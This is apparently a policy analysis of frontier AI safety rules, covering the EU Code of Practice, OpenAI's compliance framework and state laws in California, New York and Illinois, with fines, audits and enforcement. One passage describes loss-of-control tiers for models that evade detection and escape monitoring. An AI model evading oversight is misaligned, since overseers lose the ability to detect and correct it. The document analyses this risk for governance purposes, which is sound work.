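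Much of this text depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept. The standard therefore rises if the industry's methods improve, but what it requires at any given time is hard to determine, because somebody has to decide which scaffold or training method is at the forefront.

Signatories must use independent external evaluators who don't depend on them financially, with two exceptions. A company may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. It may also skip them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires equal or lower scores on quick benchmarks and no new danger. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it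 and has no reason to think it unsafe.

The Code comes close to setting a common minimum for security. Every signatory must protect its model against a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But it means that one careless open release can remove this requirement for every weaker model, from any company.

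### OpenAI's framework for California and the EU

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. The framework has three tiers for most risks, and Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to the High and Critical levels in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

| Risk and tier | Voluntary counterpart | Difference in the legal document |
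|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Tier 2 | High | Adds that the model substantially helps small organisations |
| Cyber, Tier 3 | Critical | None of substance |
| Biology and chemistry, Tier 2 | High | None of substance; keeps the comparison with the tools of 2021 |
| Biology and chemistry, Tier 3 | Critical | None of substance |
| Loss of control, Tiers 2 and 3 | Partly the AI research levels | Concerns expert-level work and evading detection; no figure for the speed of progress |
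| Manipulation | None | New category, but the published text defines no tiers |

For cyber and biology, the law led OpenAI to restate its thresholds rather than change them. The only additions are a bottom tier and a column of examples, some of which are surprisingly serious. In biology, Tier 1 can include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, as long as the overall advantage over public information is small.

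The two added categories come from the Code's list. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. A Tier 2 model can do expert-level work on long tasks and reliably evade detection. The text doesn't specify where a model with only the first ability belongs, although such a model is likely to come earlier. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. If monitoring finds nothing, the model may be harmless or may have reached Tier 3, so a company would need another kind of evidence to tell which.

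OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than testing before release. That may be right about influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model at scale. But the Code allows a company to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, and manipulation is one of the four, so the published text alone does not meet the requirement. OpenAI may have given the AI Office tiers that it left out of the public version, since the Code requires only a public summary.

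The legal document also makes weaker commitments than the voluntary one about what OpenAI will do when a model reaches a given risk tier. It does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level. It makes release and continued development depend on "acceptable levels" of risk, without defining them or listing the safeguards each tier requires. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, while the Code generally requires outside evaluation.

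This matters because OpenAI designates the new document, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. If the company broke its promise to halt at the Critical level, it could argue that the promise was never part of the framework it must legally follow. The state could reply that the Preparedness Framework also qualifies, because the law defines a framework by its function, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. A court would have to decide, and until one does, the company's strictest promise may be unenforceable.

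### The pattern at other developers

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's rules on decisions and responsibilities. All five versions date from before California's governor signed SB 53. The state's legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice. The law made that practice mandatory, so the companies didn't need to start again.

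The Code may have influenced which risks developers include in their frameworks. Google added its manipulation threshold two months after the Code made that risk compulsory, although it attributed the revision to lessons from earlier versions.

Anthropic's voluntary policy alone would not satisfy the Code, because it lacks thresholds for cyber operations, manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons. A company in this position has to extend its policy or write a second document for regulators, as OpenAI did. The second option leaves the voluntary policy unchanged, so outsiders need to read both documents to know what a developer has promised.

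Compliance documents may also start to resemble each other because companies borrow the same wording. METR (2025) has released a free safety framework template, based mainly on the Code, with sample language and placeholders. Two developers could use it to produce documents with the same headings and much of the same text but very different thresholds.

### Fines for breaking one's own framework

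California and New York both require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and each state's attorney general can sue those that don't. Promises that were once voluntary are therefore enforceable, although the developer still writes them. A developer that promises to run 50 attempts on each dangerous task breaks the law if it runs only 40, while one that promises "an appropriate number" probably doesn't break the law by running five.

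The rule therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. In 2025, xAI's framework described thresholds that the company "may utilize", and it would be very hard to prove that xAI had broken such a promise. Anthropic similarly emphasises that the goals in its safety roadmap aren't hard commitments, which is wording a cautious lawyer would recommend. However, Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite doesn't show that fines played a part.

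The laws contain some protection against vagueness. A company also commits a violation if it fails to publish a compliant framework, so it can't leave out thresholds. The amended act from the New York State Senate requires the framework to explain "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase missing from California's law. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake can still face a fine.

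A developer can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient. In both states, it has 30 days after a material change to publish the revised framework and its reasons. Suppose a company raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March and publishes the new threshold on 30 March. Until then, the public would be judging the release by a threshold the company no longer used. The laws don't require advance notice of the change, though the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and hiding the change there could be misleading.

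The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. The state laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company at that minimum earns $1 million in about 17 and a half hours and $3 million in just over two days. A single fine is not much of a deterrent to a developer that expects to gain more than a few days' revenue from an early release. The total could grow if each test or day counted as a separate violation, but the laws don't specify how to count. A public lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine, especially if the company sells to governments and banks or has shareholders.

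Violations are also hard to detect, because outsiders can't see how many attempts a developer ran. California protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification.

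*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors will examine the developer's compliance. They could catch a company that promised 50 attempts and ran 40, but would find it much harder to fault one that promised "an appropriate number". The audit therefore makes precise promises riskier to break but has little effect on vague ones. If auditors also had to report which promises were too vague to check, companies would gain less from writing vague ones.

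### Enforcement and guidance by December 2026

Most of these powers are new. The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on advanced models on 2 August 2026, and of the three state laws, only California's is in force. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, so the first legally required audits in the United States are more than a year away.

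By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. From the same date, the state's emergency office must begin publishing anonymised summaries of serious incidents. Neither task includes advice on where to set a capability threshold.

New York will have more capacity for continuous supervision because it is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which developers will fund. Large developers must file a statement with the office before operating a covered model in the state. The office can also recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, the first due in 2028. LegiScan lists guidance among the duties of Illinois's emergency management agency.

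The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office might lack the staff to use the reports it receives. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and asked for faster hiring and better pay. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the size threshold within a few years. If the Office had to read hundreds of reports, it could give much less attention to whether each company's tiers made sense.

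A federal law could still replace part of this system. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York let officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A federal law that adopted the White House accord's four layers of control unchanged would add auditors and board committees without defining what level of capability is dangerous.

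### What the laws have narrowed

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the rules are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) supports the first view, noting that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from California and New York. For a developer's compliance department, the remaining differences are mainly in deadlines and audits. For example, California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York allows 72 hours. But the laws are easy to harmonize partly because none of them sets a capability threshold, the subject on which developers disagree most.

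The laws have narrowed the differences in whether developers have a framework, which risks it covers and how openly they change it. Nvidia's framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, but the company will have to describe some if it trains a model above California's size limit. For companies that sign it, the Code also narrows the differences in security and in who may act as an outside evaluator. It could do the same for testing depth if the AI Office expects companies to follow its guide of 20 business days.

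The differences between developers' thresholds have hardly changed. OpenAI copied its cyber and biology thresholds into its legal document nearly word for word, and the laws would allow another company to set stricter or laxer ones. At most, the laws make these differences easier to see. The public gets redacted summaries, while the AI Office gets the number and kind of tests, the elicitation methods, the scores and the reasoning from every signatory. That is most of the information that outside comparisons of developers have lacked.

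The Office could therefore do something close to what the Basel Committee did for banks. It could work out which tier one model's results would reach under each company's framework, then publish the spread without naming the companies. The Code doesn't require this comparison, but it allows the Office to ask for more test samples and for the records behind a company's decisions, so the main obstacles are staffing and confidentiality rather than a lack of evidence.
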